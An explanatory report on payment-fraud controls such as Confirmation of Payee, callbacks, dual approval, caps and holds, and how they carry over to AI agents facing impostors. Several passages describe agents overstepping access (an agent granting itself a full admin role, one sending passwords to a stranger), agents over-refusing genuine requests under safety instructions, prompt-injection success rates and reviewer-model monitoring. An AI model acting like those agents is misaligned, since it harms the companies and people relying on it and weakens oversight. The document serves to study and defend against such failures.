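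Banks in several countries now compare the payee's name with the name on the account before a payment is sent. The payer enters a name and an account number, and the payer's bank sends both to the bank that holds the account. That bank checks the name against its records, and the payer sees whether it matches fully, partly or not at all. Britain calls this Confirmation of Payee. According to Electronic Payments International, the country's six largest banking groups, which handle about 90% of its bank transfers, had all introduced it by 30 June 2020. The EU's version, Verification of Payee, became compulsory on 9 October 2025.

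The services are certainly in heavy use, but their effect on fraud is much less clear.

- The UK regulator found that Confirmation of Payee had reduced misdirected payments and prevented an even larger rise in scams, Vixio reports. That conclusion rests on an estimate of how much scams would have risen without it.
- Australians used their version more than 100 million times between July 2025 and March 2026. In Australian Payments Plus' *Banks hit major milestones as scam-fighting technology stops thousands of risky transfers* (2026), one bank counted over 450,000 payments that customers abandoned after a "no match" result. Some of those customers had presumably just mistyped something.
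- About 5% of checks on Scottish public-sector payments should lead to a fraud inquiry, according to the Scottish Government (2025). That is a share of cases worth investigating and not a count of frauds.
- In a survey reported in Latvijas Banka's *Results from the first months of the Instant Verification Service*, 68% of Latvians had noticed the check. Half of those said that such services had helped prevent incorrect transfers, which again includes honest mistakes.

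None of these figures gives the share of frauds that the check stops. Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026), a large British study, does not give it either, because it covered only the rules on reimbursing victims and publishing banks' fraud data.

French fraud figures don't show whether Verification of Payee reduces fraud either. Losses from fraudulent transfers rose 37% in 2025, to €485 million, but Verification of Payee applied for less than three months of that year. French police learned of 640 cases of false payment orders against organizations in 2025, down from 680 in 2024, but losses from these cases rose from €36 million to €43 million.

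False alarms are a serious problem. Natixis CIB's *Verification of Payee* reports that a system serving most French banks found a full or partial match for 80% of 180 million transactions in the first month, which leaves about 36 million without a match. The Observatoire's figures imply roughly 290,000 fraudulent transfers in France in 2025, or about 24,000 a month. Even if all of those had failed the check, fewer than one in a thousand failed checks would have involved fraud. A clerk who sees the warning mostly for innocent reasons, such as a supplier that trades under a different name, will learn to ignore it.

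The check also misses some frauds because it establishes only whether a name matches an account, not whether the company should be paying the account holder.

| Fraud | Callback to the contact on record | Name check |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's real name with the criminal's account number | Catches it | Usually catches it, if the payer heeds the warning |
| False chief executive orders a payment to an unknown company | Catches it if the call goes to the real chief executive | Misses it, because the criminal gives the account holder's true name |
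| Criminal opens an account in a name close to the supplier's | Catches it | May show a full or partial match |
| Criminal has hijacked the supplier's phone number | Misses it | Catches it if the names differ |
| Payment goes abroad or in a foreign currency | Works as usual | Often unavailable |

The name check is half enforced when judged by the three questions. The bank's software compares the names every time, but a payer who sees "no match" can usually still send the payment. If an AI agent prepares the payment, the warning is just more text for the model to interpret, and a fraudster can explain the mismatch in advance by mentioning a new parent company in an email. Payment software could fully enforce the check by holding the first payment to any new account until the name matches and someone has completed a callback.

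The Banque de France (2026) expects payments made through AI agents to comply with the requirement for strong authentication of the payer. Authentication establishes who approved a payment, but it doesn't stop an employee or agent who believes an impostor from approving one.

### One email about new bank details, two designs

Suppose a company owes £48,000 to Brightwell Tiles, a regular supplier, and a criminal has taken over the mailbox of Brightwell's bookkeeper. The criminal replies in the existing conversation about the invoice, giving new bank details and a phone number for any questions. The company's AI agent reads the message, which passes every email authentication check.

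In the first design, the agent can edit supplier records and prepare payments, and it has instructions to verify suspicious changes. Little about this email is suspicious, so the agent may enter the new account without checking. A more cautious agent may reply to ask for confirmation, but the criminal will confirm the change, as happened with Inoteq. The criminal will also answer if the agent calls the number in the email. The company then logs the change as confirmed and pays the criminal £48,000.

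*ClawSafety* (2026), a set of security tests on AI agents, shows how such judgments can fail. In one test, an email from a trusted colleague requested changes to some settings. The agent checked the new values against five other files, all of which contradicted them, and flagged the email as likely BEC. It did not flag a change that correspondence seemed to have announced weeks before. Baltimore's impostor also spent months preparing the city's staff. Comparing files is even less useful for bank details, because a supplier's genuine new account contradicts the old records just as a false one does.

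In the second design, the agent has no tool for editing bank details and can only submit a change request to payment software. The software puts the invoice on hold until Brightwell's finance manager answers. It looks her up in a supplier directory that the agent cannot edit, then sends her a request through a supplier website, where she logs in with a passkey. She has to type in the new account number herself, and the software activates the account only if her number matches the one in the change request.

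Brightwell's finance manager knows nothing about a new bank and rejects the request, whatever the agent believed. If Brightwell had changed banks, she would have entered the number and received the payment perhaps a day late. Every change goes through the same procedure, so the agent never has to decide which ones look suspicious enough to check.

If the company prefers a phone call, an employee can make it, as long as the software supplies the number and releases the payment only after the finance manager's answer is on record. That way, skipping the call delays the payment instead of sending it to a criminal.

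The supplier directory now needs as much protection as the bank details, so the software should confirm any new contact through an existing one. The agent must also be unable to release an invoice by marking it urgent. If the finance manager has left Brightwell, the request should go to another contact on file, or to an employee who can find one independently, and never back to the email conversation.

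### When another agent answers

Brightwell may also use an AI agent to answer its phone and mail. The company then calls the right number, and Brightwell's agent confirms the new account. But if the agent searched the bookkeeper's mailbox for the answer, it may have found the criminal's message among the sent emails and reported the change as genuine. In that case, the company has used a second channel, but the information still comes from the hijacked mailbox, as in J.P. Morgan's scenario of the accounting department that consulted its finance chief's email.

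Agreement between agents can also look like stronger evidence than it is. Shapira and colleagues tested two agents with a story about stolen accounts. One agent objected to the sender's offer of other proof: "You're offering authentication methods you control." This is the principle behind the callback. Yet both agents relied on the supposedly stolen Discord account, so each was wrong to treat the other's agreement as further support.

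A useful confirmation between agents needs several things that don't depend on either model's judgment:

- Brightwell's agent takes the answer from a record of the company's own bank accounts that incoming messages cannot change.
- A person at Brightwell with authority over payments has approved the current entry in that record, using a passkey or similar proof.
- Brightwell's system states the account number without receiving it in the question, so that an agent inclined to agree has nothing to agree with.
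- The system signs the answer with a cryptographic key that the customer already has on file, and the signature covers this particular request.

The human approval matters because the signature shows only that the answer came from Brightwell's system, not that anyone at Brightwell made a decision. The customer should keep a record of that approval with the answer so that agents don't lose it in later handoffs.

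With these conditions in place, the language models contribute very little. The customer's software compares the account number in an email with the one in Brightwell's protected record, which it could do without any conversation between agents. A criminal who had changed that record would still get the payment, just as he would if a Brightwell employee looked up the number there and read it over the phone.

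## Two approvers, spending limits and waiting periods

Several older controls limit what a criminal can gain after he gets past a callback and deceives someone with the power to act. Some require a second person to approve the payment, or use software to cap it or hold it for a few days. Others ensure that the deceived employee has no access to what the criminal wants.

### Three employees and one forged email

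Accountants call the underlying principle separation of duties, meaning that no one person controls every step of a transaction. At a company that follows it, the clerk who enters suppliers' bank details doesn't pay them, and whoever prepares a payment can't release it. Dual control applies the same idea to a single action. These controls work well against a dishonest employee, who then needs an accomplice, but an impostor can get past them by convincing everyone involved with the same story.

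This happened in September 2014 at Medidata, an American clinical-trial software company. Medidata later sued its insurer, and the United States District Court for the Southern District of New York set out the facts in *Medidata Solutions, Inc. v. Federal Insurance Co* (2017). An accounts payable employee received an email that showed the president's name, email address and photograph. It said that a confidential acquisition was close and that a lawyer would contact her. A man claiming to be the lawyer phoned the same day and demanded a wire transfer. She told him she needed an email from the president, and approval from a vice president and the director of revenue.

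All three employees then received a group email in the president's name, asking one to enter the payment and the other two to approve it. They did so in the bank's online system, and $4,770,226 went to the criminal. Nobody broke the rule, but both approvers relied on the same forged email as the employee who entered the payment, and she had told the criminal whose approval he needed.

Two days later the "lawyer" asked for another transfer. The employee prepared it and the director again approved it, but this time the vice president noticed a suspicious address in the "Reply To" field. The employee wrote a new email to the president, who answered that he had requested nothing. The same approvers had missed the first fraud under the same rule, and they caught this one because one of them looked at a different line of the email.

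Staff can also get around the rule. In 2018 the SEC, which regulates US financial markets, reported on nine companies that had lost about $100 million in total to fraudulent emails. *SEC Report Calls for Better Internal Accounting Controls for Cyber-Related Threats* (2018), a summary by the law firm Covington, describes an accounting employee who ignored a dual-authorization rule and told unqualified subordinates to initiate the payments. Subordinates following a boss's orders don't provide an independent check. Gibson Dunn (2018), another law firm, quotes the SEC's view that the companies had payment procedures but that staff "did not sufficiently understand" them.

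Nearly all organizations have approval rules, though they may not always follow them. AFP, an American association for corporate finance staff, surveyed 465 practitioners in January 2026 (AFP, 2026). It found that 94% of their organizations require senior managers to sign off on transactions above a threshold, and 91% prohibit staff from starting a payment on the basis of an email. Eighty-four percent of respondents rated senior sign-off effective or very effective, compared with 94% for callbacks.

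Those ratings are opinions, and other answers in the survey are less reassuring. Among organizations that experienced payment fraud in 2025, 48% of the smaller ones and 66% of those with revenue of at least $1 billion lost money. These figures include forged checks, so they don't measure how often sign-off fails. But one respondent described a case in which a criminal took over a supplier's mailbox and sent false invoices. The invoices passed "all approval steps", and someone entered the new bank details before the treasury department could confirm them. A senior manager who sees a normal amount owed to a regular supplier has little reason to refuse.

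### Caps, holds and narrow access

| Control | What it stops | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Different people prepare and approve | An impostor who has deceived only one of them | A forged email that deceives both, or a false account number already in the supplier's record |
| A cap on the total paid per day | One huge transfer, or many smaller ones on the same day | Fraud below the cap, repeated until someone discovers it |
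| A hold on the first payment to a new or changed account | Fraud that comes to light during the hold | Fraud that nobody looks into during the hold |
| Access limited to what the job needs | Requests for data or actions outside the deceived person's job | Requests within the job, such as paying a false invoice |

A daily cap limits a criminal's total take to the cap multiplied by the number of days before someone discovers the fraud. If Arup's payment software had allowed no more than HK$5 million a day in total to accounts it had never paid before, seven days of fraud would have cost at most HK$35 million instead of HK$200 million. A cap on each transfer would have been much less effective, because the criminals could have asked for more transfers. The agents that He and colleagues tested didn't add up a series of growing payments, but software can do so easily.

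A waiting period gives a company time to discover a fraud before the money leaves. If Medidata's bank had held first payments to new accounts for three working days, the $4.77 million would still have been there when the vice president noticed the odd address, although the criminal might have waited for the money before asking for more. AFP recommends allowing more time before payments and examining emergency ones closely. But its list of eight controls against BEC doesn't include a waiting period, so the survey doesn't show how many companies use one.

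Supplier fraud takes longer to discover. According to Covington, some of the companies in the SEC's report learned of it only when the real suppliers asked about overdue invoices. A three-day hold alone would not have helped them, so the software has to confirm the new account with the supplier's existing contact during the hold.

Help desks can use the same controls. A limit of one reset per account per day would have blocked the second and third calls to Clorox, though not the first. Delaying every reset by a day would keep employees who lose their phones from working. A compromise is to let a newly attached phone open email at once but block it from changing bank details or administrator settings until the next day, after the system has notified the employee through the old contact details.

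Security engineers use the term "least privilege" for giving each person or program only the permissions its job requires. Over six days in April 2016, impostors persuaded support staff at the investment firm Voya Financial Advisors to reset the logins of three contractors who worked as its representatives. Those three accounts gave the impostors access to a system holding personal information on about 5,600 customers, according to Covington. The same resets would have exposed far fewer people if each representative could have opened only a few records at a time, or only those of clients with current business.

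An agent with a company inbox needs similar limits. The one that Varonis tested could not have sent passwords to a stranger if it had no access to them. But permissions tend to widen because broad ones are convenient. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, about half of the people who ran Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from the command line had written rules that let some commands run without asking. Many of the rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Agents can also grant too much access. When someone at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, it chose a role with full administrative control, and a separate reviewing model blocked the change.

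Caps, holds and narrow access do well on the three questions. They check an amount, the age of an account number or the role of whoever is acting. Software enforces them, so they don't depend on anyone noticing that something is wrong. Replacing the clerk with an agent therefore changes little, as long as the agent can't raise its own cap, shorten a hold or grant itself permissions. Limits on hourly and daily totals become more important, though, because an agent can send more payments in a minute than a clerk can in a day.

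### How much a second approver adds

Dual control is harder to carry over to AI agents. Software can require a second party's approval, but this helps only if that party would refuse a fraudulent request that the first one approved.

Suppose each of two approvers misses 10% of frauds. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. Approvers who read the same email, however, tend to miss the same frauds. The correlation *r* measures this tendency. At *r* = 0, one approver's miss gives no information about the other's. At *r* = 1, they always miss the same frauds. If each approver misses a share *p*, the share that passes both is

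*p*² + *r* · *p*(1 − *p*)

The *p*² is what independent approvers would both miss. The rest is the covariance of their misses, the extra overlap that correlation adds. (Whether an approver misses a given fraud is a yes-or-no variable with variance *p*(1 − *p*), and multiplying that variance by *r* gives the covariance.)

| Correlation *r* | Frauds that pass both approvers | Chance that one approver misses a fraud the other has missed |
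|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second approver stops fewer than half of the frauds that the first misses, while an independent one would stop 90%. Making both approvers more careful would help less than making them independent. If each halved their miss rate from 10% to 5% but they remained as correlated, 2.6% of frauds would still pass, compared with 1% for two independent approvers who each miss 10%.

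### When both approvers are models

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured this correlation for language models that judge which of two answers is better. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 are made by different companies, and each judged 91% to 93% of the cases correctly. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The formula gives a similar ratio for two models that are each wrong 8% of the time, since both would be wrong in 4.8% of cases, compared with 0.6% if their errors were independent.

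In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Together they provided about as much information as two independent judges, and when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Panels of people were roughly twice as independent on the same questions, although that estimate treats the human judges as interchangeable.

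Buying the second model from another company therefore doesn't guarantee an independent check. In Kohli's panel, the two models whose errors matched most closely were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from rival companies. However, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are substantially more correlated between models that share a developer or an underlying architecture, and also between models that are individually accurate. Two copies of one model that receive the same email are the extreme case. Hossain and colleagues found that weaker, openly available models shared far fewer errors with the leading ones, with a correlation of only 0.07. But those models were wrong about a third of the time, so one used as an approver would refuse many genuine payments.

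None of these experiments involved fraud, so the correlation for false invoices could be lower or higher. It may well be higher when a criminal chooses the words, since he can look for wording that deceives both approvers.

### When the approver is a tired person

People make different mistakes from models, which is a good reason to have a person approve what an agent prepares. However, the person may not read the request before approving it.

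Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in which they had to approve or refuse an agent's commands. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. A reviewing model that received the same commands blocked 937 (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

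Anthropic was justifying a decision to replace human approval with that model, and the testers had no code of their own to lose. The decline over a session is harder to dismiss, although testers who reached 50 prompts quickly may have been less careful from the start.

The model missed 116 commands, and people caught only 6 of those, so requiring both to approve would have reduced the number missed only to 110. These counts give a correlation of about 0.09 between human and model misses, which is close to independence, but a second approver adds little protection if that person approves almost everything.

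In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's prompts. Most prompts are presumably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against reading repeated approval as trust, because it could also come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. Some users skip review altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and in 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking for approval.

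Asking people for approval less often may not be enough to restore their attention. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in which 113 people outside the software industry each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. Participants who had to approve every action allowed 40% of those seven. Others first wrote their own rules and mostly chose "ask me", which reduced the prompts from 18 to about 11. When their rules referred an out-of-task action back to them, they approved it 67% of the time.

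One of the seven actions was a harmless call to the airport, which almost everyone approved. Without it, the figures are 32% and 61%, so the gap remains. The comparison isn't fully randomized, because participants in the rules group saw only the actions they had chosen to see. Still, the "never" rules blocked every action they covered, regardless of the participant's mood at the time.

### What the approver needs to see

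An approver who reads only the agent's summary is likely to repeat the agent's mistake. If the agent has accepted a false claim that Brightwell Tiles changed banks, its summary will describe a routine update from a regular supplier. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, found that language models acting as approvers caught 98% of bad requests when given the actual transaction, but only 30% when given the agent's description of it. Human approvers can also lack information: *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that some products show only "Allow this action?" with no context, so users have to guess.

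Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a reviewing model that receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but none of the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. This is sensible protection against an agent that exceeds what the user authorized, though an early version still missed 17% of 52 real cases. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission.

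That design assumes that the user is genuine. If an impostor wrote the messages, the reviewer finds that the action matches the impostor's request. A similar problem arises when one agent delegates work to another. Anthropic explains that the first agent's instruction then takes the place of the user's message, so the task looks fully authorized. The receiving agent is in the same position as the subordinates in the SEC's report, and a company shouldn't count that agent's agreement as a second approval.

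Even the true details of a transaction may not be enough for an approver. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) observes that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside it. With Brightwell, everything is correct except the account number, which someone may have changed weeks earlier. The approver therefore needs the original email with its full sender details, and a record of when the account number last changed and who confirmed the change. Medidata's vice president found the clue in the "Reply To" field, which a summary would probably have left out.

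But all three Medidata employees had the original email when they sent the first payment. What finally exposed the fraud was a new message to the real president. An approver errs differently from the preparer mainly by checking something the criminal did not supply, such as the supplier's own answer through a protected channel. Without that, dual control is a judgment check that happens to need two signatures. (Companies should still accept it when their bank offers it, partly because refusing can affect who bears a loss.)

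### The cost in speed

Companies use agents to save time, and having a person approve every payment uses up much of the time saved. This is a fair objection to universal approval, but a much weaker one to controls that apply only to risky payments.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a design in which software blocks forbidden actions, allows low-risk ones automatically and sends the rest to a person. It sorts actions by whether they can be undone and how much damage they could do. Claude Code's reviewing model works similarly. Reading files and editing within a project go ahead without review. A quick filter examines all other actions, and a slower check then examines any that look suspicious. In Anthropic's test on 10,000 real actions, the full process wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless ones. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted it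 completed about 25% more code changes, though teams that adopt such a tool may differ in other ways.

For payments, it is fairly easy to separate those an agent can make alone from those a person should check. Suppose a company pays 1,000 invoices a month, of which 970 are for usual amounts to accounts it has paid before. An agent can pay those immediately, since the money goes to the real supplier and an impostor gains little. The other 30 involve a new account, changed details or an unusually large sum. If software holds these for three days and sends them to a person, that person can examine one or two each working day and make a phone call about each. Approving all 1,000 would mean checking nearly 50 a day. After about that many prompts, Anthropic's testers were catching one dangerous command in 20.

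Most invoices fall due weeks after they arrive, so a three-day hold that starts on arrival rarely makes a payment late. The hold causes trouble when a company has to pay an unfamiliar account the same day. Some of these urgent payments are legitimate, but someone impersonating a chief executive asks for the same kind of payment. A company can keep a senior employee available to confirm such requests by phone.

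## Training, suspicion and the freedom to refuse

Caps and holds work even if the clerk believes the impostor. Most organizations also teach staff to recognize impostors and tell them they may refuse one. These defenses depend on human judgment. Their counterparts for AI agents are the warnings a company writes into an agent's instructions, the training a developer gives the model, and the developer's published rules on whom the model should obey.

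### What a warning achieves, and for how long

Few people expect to be fooled. CREST, a British center for security research, describes a survey of Dutch academics in which nobody said they would install software for a stranger on the phone, and 3% said they would give a stranger their office key. When researchers made those requests to employees, 40% installed the software and 59% handed over the key. According to the University of Twente (2017), people often handed over all their keys, including those to their home and car.

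Warnings made employees less likely to comply. In the experiment on handing over keys, described in *The persuasion and security awareness experiment*, Bullée, Montoya and colleagues (2015) sent 31 people to the offices of 118 employees. Half the employees, chosen at random, had received material about such tricks. Of those, 37% gave up their keys, compared with 62.5% of the rest. (CREST puts the second figure at 59%, possibly because its figure covers more people.) In the phone experiment, according to CREST, 17% of the warned employees installed the software, compared with 40% of the others.

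The protection wore off, though. Bullée and colleagues' *Telephone-based social engineering attacks* describes calls to 48 university researchers on a single Monday. The callers told each researcher that their computer was sending spam and that a program from an outside website would fix it. Some of the researchers had received a leaflet on how scams work and a card holder printed with a reminder to verify all requests.

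| Employees | Installed the program | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No warning, or none they remembered | 12 of 26 (46%) | 29% to 65% |
| Warned one week earlier | 1 of 11 (9%) | 2% to 38% |
| Warned two weeks earlier | 6 of 11 (55%) | 28% to 79% |

Each warned group had eleven people, too few to measure how quickly a warning wears off. The researchers also counted anyone who had forgotten the leaflet as unwarned, so the groups may differ in attentiveness as well as in what they received. But fading is a common finding. In earlier studies of security courses, quiz scores had fallen back to their starting level after four or five months, and in one case after a month.

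That summary comes from *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, which analyzes a much larger experiment at UC San Diego Health. In 2023 the hospital system sent 19,789 employees one simulated phishing email a month for eight months. Employees who clicked the link saw a training page, except those in a control group, who saw an ordinary error message.

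Training lowered the share who clicked by 1.7 percentage points on average. The wording of the email mattered far more, with about 2% clicking on a message about their Outlook password and 31% on one about vacation policy. On the vacation email, the four trained groups' click rates were within a percentage point of the control group's. About 10% of employees had clicked on a link after the first month, and 56% had by the end.

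The result was poor partly because few people read the training. Employees closed the page immediately in 37% to 51% of cases, depending on the version, and finished only 24% of the sessions. The odds of clicking later were 19% lower for employees who completed an interactive exercise than for those who saw one and didn't finish it. The exercise may have caused the difference, or careful people may be more likely to finish.

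The hospital's compulsory annual course made no measurable difference either. Employees who had taken it within the past month clicked about as often as those who were more than a year behind. This gives little reason to expect a benefit from repeating the course, though it doesn't quite prove the course useless, because the experiment had no group that had never taken it.

Timing and audience may explain why a leaflet cut compliance by more than half in one experiment, while training barely changed it in the other. The leaflet went out shortly before the attack, to people who hadn't already failed a test. The hospital's training reached only those who had clicked, a month or more before the next email. Ho and colleagues also cite an experiment in which emails that only threatened consequences for failing worked as well as training. The useful part may be the reminder that an attack could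 come soon, but a company can't keep its staff expecting one all year.

### A fraud that failed on a book title

An employee's suspicion does occasionally stop an impostor. *Ferrari exec foils deepfake attempt by asking the scammer a question* (Lepido, 2024) describes one such case. In July 2024, a Ferrari executive received WhatsApp messages about a secret acquisition. They appeared to come from the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, but the number was unfamiliar. In a live phone call that followed, the caller convincingly imitated Vigna's southern Italian accent, said the matter was too confidential for his usual phone, and asked for a currency-hedge transaction.

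The executive noticed something slightly mechanical in the voice. He apologized, said he needed to identify the caller, and asked for the title of the book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier. The caller hung up. This account comes from unnamed people familiar with the episode, and Ferrari declined to comment.

The question was a form of knowledge-based authentication, which usually works badly. It worked here because the executive invented the question on the spot and the answer came from a recent exchange between two people. Nobody could have prepared for it in the way the Co-op's impostor could prepare for a fixed set of security questions.

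Other employees would find it hard to copy what the executive did. He had talked with Vigna within the past week and was senior enough to challenge him. Someone in accounts at a large company may never have had a conversation with the chief executive that they could ask about. If Vigna had recommended the book by email, a criminal with access to his mailbox could have found the title. The executive also had to become suspicious before he would ask the question. Hanging up and calling Vigna's usual number would have exposed the fraud even if the executive had noticed nothing wrong with the voice and shared no memory with Vigna.

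An AI agent could ask a similar question, but the question would protect it less. Most of its information about an executive is in files and messages, which someone who has hijacked the executive's account may also be able to search. The agent might also accept a plausible wrong answer, as some of the models did when they graded their own quizzes in Abbas and Xu's study.

### Permission to refuse a superior

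Many employees would not risk keeping their boss waiting while they tested him on his reading, as the executive would have done if the caller had really been Vigna.

An employee who doubts a genuine order and refuses it annoys her boss the same day. If she obeys a false one despite her doubts, the company loses money, perhaps weeks later, and she may reasonably say that she did what she was told. The nurses in Hofling's study gave this kind of reason for obeying a doctor they had never met. Training may help an employee recognize a false order, but it doesn't make refusing any safer for her. Only her employer can do that, by giving her permission to refuse, so this defense depends on the organization rather than on her character.

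In practice, the chief executive would tell staff in advance that they should check any payment order given in his name, however urgent, and that nobody will be punished for the delay. He also has to accept the checks himself. If he loses his temper the first time a clerk calls him back about a real payment, everyone in accounts will learn that it isn't safe to check his orders. Where staff believe the rule, an email that forbids them to phone the chief executive, like the one FACC's team leader received, contradicts what he has already told them.

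The evidence for this is indirect. In the key experiment, half the visitors claimed some authority, and Bullée and colleagues found that the claim had no significant effect. But a stranger who claims authority is much less intimidating than someone who controls your next promotion, and 118 employees are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

An employee with permission to refuse a request must still decide when to refuse. Payment software removes that decision if it holds the transfer until someone has completed a callback. The employee doesn't have to defy anyone, because she can truthfully say she has no way to release the money.

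An agent has no career to protect, but developers train it to be helpful and companies instruct it to complete tasks. Unless someone also trains or instructs it to treat refusal as an acceptable result, it may behave like an employee who doesn't know she can say no.

### Warnings in the agent's instructions

A company can put its warning in the agent's instructions, where it accompanies every request, so it can't go unread or wear off after two weeks. The warning can still fail. Varonis instructed an agent to verify identities, but the agent sent out passwords anyway.

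A warning that works can also make the agent refuse more genuine requests. In the Chinese-language tests by He and colleagues, safety instructions cut successful attacks on GPT-5.4 from 18% to 0.6% but raised the share of genuine requests it refused from 45% to 55%. Whether the instructions are worth adding depends on what share of requests are false. The following results show those rates applied to 1,000 requests.

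| False requests per 1,000 | Frauds the warning prevents | Extra genuine requests refused | Extra refusals per fraud prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.7 | 99 | 57 |
| 100 | 17 | 90 | 5 |

Delaying 57 large payments to stop one fraud might be acceptable, but at a help desk the same ratio would leave 57 more employees unable to work, on top of the hundreds the agent was already refusing. The numbers could be better in practice, since these come from tests designed around deception rather than an ordinary week at work.

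Instructions can also limit an agent's task. The Decoder reports that OpenAI advises users to give agents explicit instructions and to avoid broad ones, such as telling an agent to review their emails and take whatever action is needed. Under that broad instruction, an impostor's request for a customer list looks like part of the task. If the user asks only for a summary of the day's emails, sending the list to anyone is outside the task. The agent then doesn't have to detect a lie, but it does have to stay within the task.

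### Training a model against deception

Developers can also change the model itself. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Hardens ChatGPT Atlas Against Prompt Injection Attacks* reports that OpenAI trains language models as automated attackers. The company uses reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to teach them to find prompt injections that unfold over many steps. When they find a new kind of attack that works, OpenAI trains updated versions of the agent to resist it.

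This avoids the main problem at UC San Diego Health, where people closed the training page, because a model can't skip its training. Every copy of the updated model gets the same training, including those that would never have fallen for the attack. But the training covers only the attacks that somebody has found, and criminals can look for others.

A small failure rate matters more when a criminal can repeat the attempt. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) cites figures that OpenAI reported in October 2026. The model resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones, which arrive in outside material such as an email or a web page. So 2.87% of the indirect attacks succeeded. If attempts were independent, a criminal would have an even chance of at least one success after 24 indirect attempts and a 95% chance after 100. At the failure rate for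 direct injections, 100 attempts would give him about a 1% chance.

Resistance to injection may also not carry over fully to agent phishing. For injection, a developer can teach a fairly simple rule: treat text in a document as information, never as an order. An agent that handles a company's inbox can't apply that rule strictly, because its job is to act on emailed requests. It has to judge whether a polite request comes from a real colleague or an impostor. In tests by He and colleagues, impostors deceived GPT-6 in about one in six Chinese-language attacks. Those tests differed from the injection test, but a company can't assume that 97% resistance to injection means 97% resistance to impostors.

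### Developers' rules on whom to obey

Developers also publish documents describing how their models should behave. OpenAI released the current version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight.

The part of OpenAI's Model Spec that matters for claims of authority is the "chain of command". OpenAI says each instruction gets an authority level, which the model uses to settle conflicts between instructions from different sources. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model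 Spec*, compared the new version with the old and found this hierarchy fundamentally unchanged.

On that logic, a user who types that he is the developer is still a user. Models already seem to handle this simple case well, since all five that Abbas and Xu tested rejected a bare claim to be their developer. But someone impersonating a finance director doesn't need to claim a higher level, because he can claim to be the user or a colleague the user would want to help. If he writes from the director's hijacked account, the model has good reason to give him the director's authority. The chain of command determines what each level is authorized to do, but it relies on something outside the model to authenticate the person at each level.

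Several of the changes that Mowshowitz lists bear on impostors:

- The document now names manipulation by third parties as a source of risk.
- It tells the model not to get around a restriction by delegating the task or acting indirectly. This matters where one agent could ask another to make a payment that it may not make itself.
- It tells the model to treat side effects as real even if someone describes the task as a simulation or test, unless it has explicit instructions otherwise. An impostor who calls a reset a harmless drill should therefore get nowhere, provided that he can't also pass off his own message as the explicit instruction.

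The revision also adds guidance on using earlier conversations and memories to understand what people want. This context could expose a request that doesn't fit the user's habits, but it could also help an impostor who, like the one in Baltimore, has spent months building a false history, because the context would include that history.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) plays a similar role for the company's Claude models. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's emphasis on rules of action. Character might help a model handle a pretext that no rule anticipated, but an outsider can more easily test whether a model follows a rule. Both documents describe how the developer wants its models to behave, and a particular product may behave differently. Anthropic notes that some of its models for specialized uses don't fully fit the constitution. OpenAI acknowledged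 in an earlier version of its *Model Spec* (2025) that its production models did not yet fully reflect the document. A company therefore has to test the agent it uses, with its own tools and instructions.

### Better suspicion or outside limits

People who want to protect agents from impostors disagree about where to put most of the effort. Some expect training to produce models that are more consistently suspicious than any human staff. Others think some impostors will always persuade the model, so limits on what the agent can do have to be enforced outside it.

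OpenAI has written in support of both views. In its March 2026 article on prompt injection, it expects a "maximally intelligent" model to resist social engineering better than a human agent, but adds that using one won't always be feasible or worth the cost. A few months earlier, in a post quoted by Fortune (2025), OpenAI compared prompt injection to scams and social engineering and said it was unlikely ever to be fully "solved". The Decoder considers that comparison misleading. The comparison is loose, because copies of one model share the same weaknesses, while weaknesses mostly vary from clerk to clerk.

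The case for training agents to be suspicious is stronger than the record of staff training suggests. Claude Sonnet 5 caught every adapted phishing email that Tan and colleagues sent it, while other models often complied with similar emails. These agents all had the same job, so the difference must lie largely in the models, and developers can presumably reduce it. The staff training at UC San Diego Health produced a much smaller difference.

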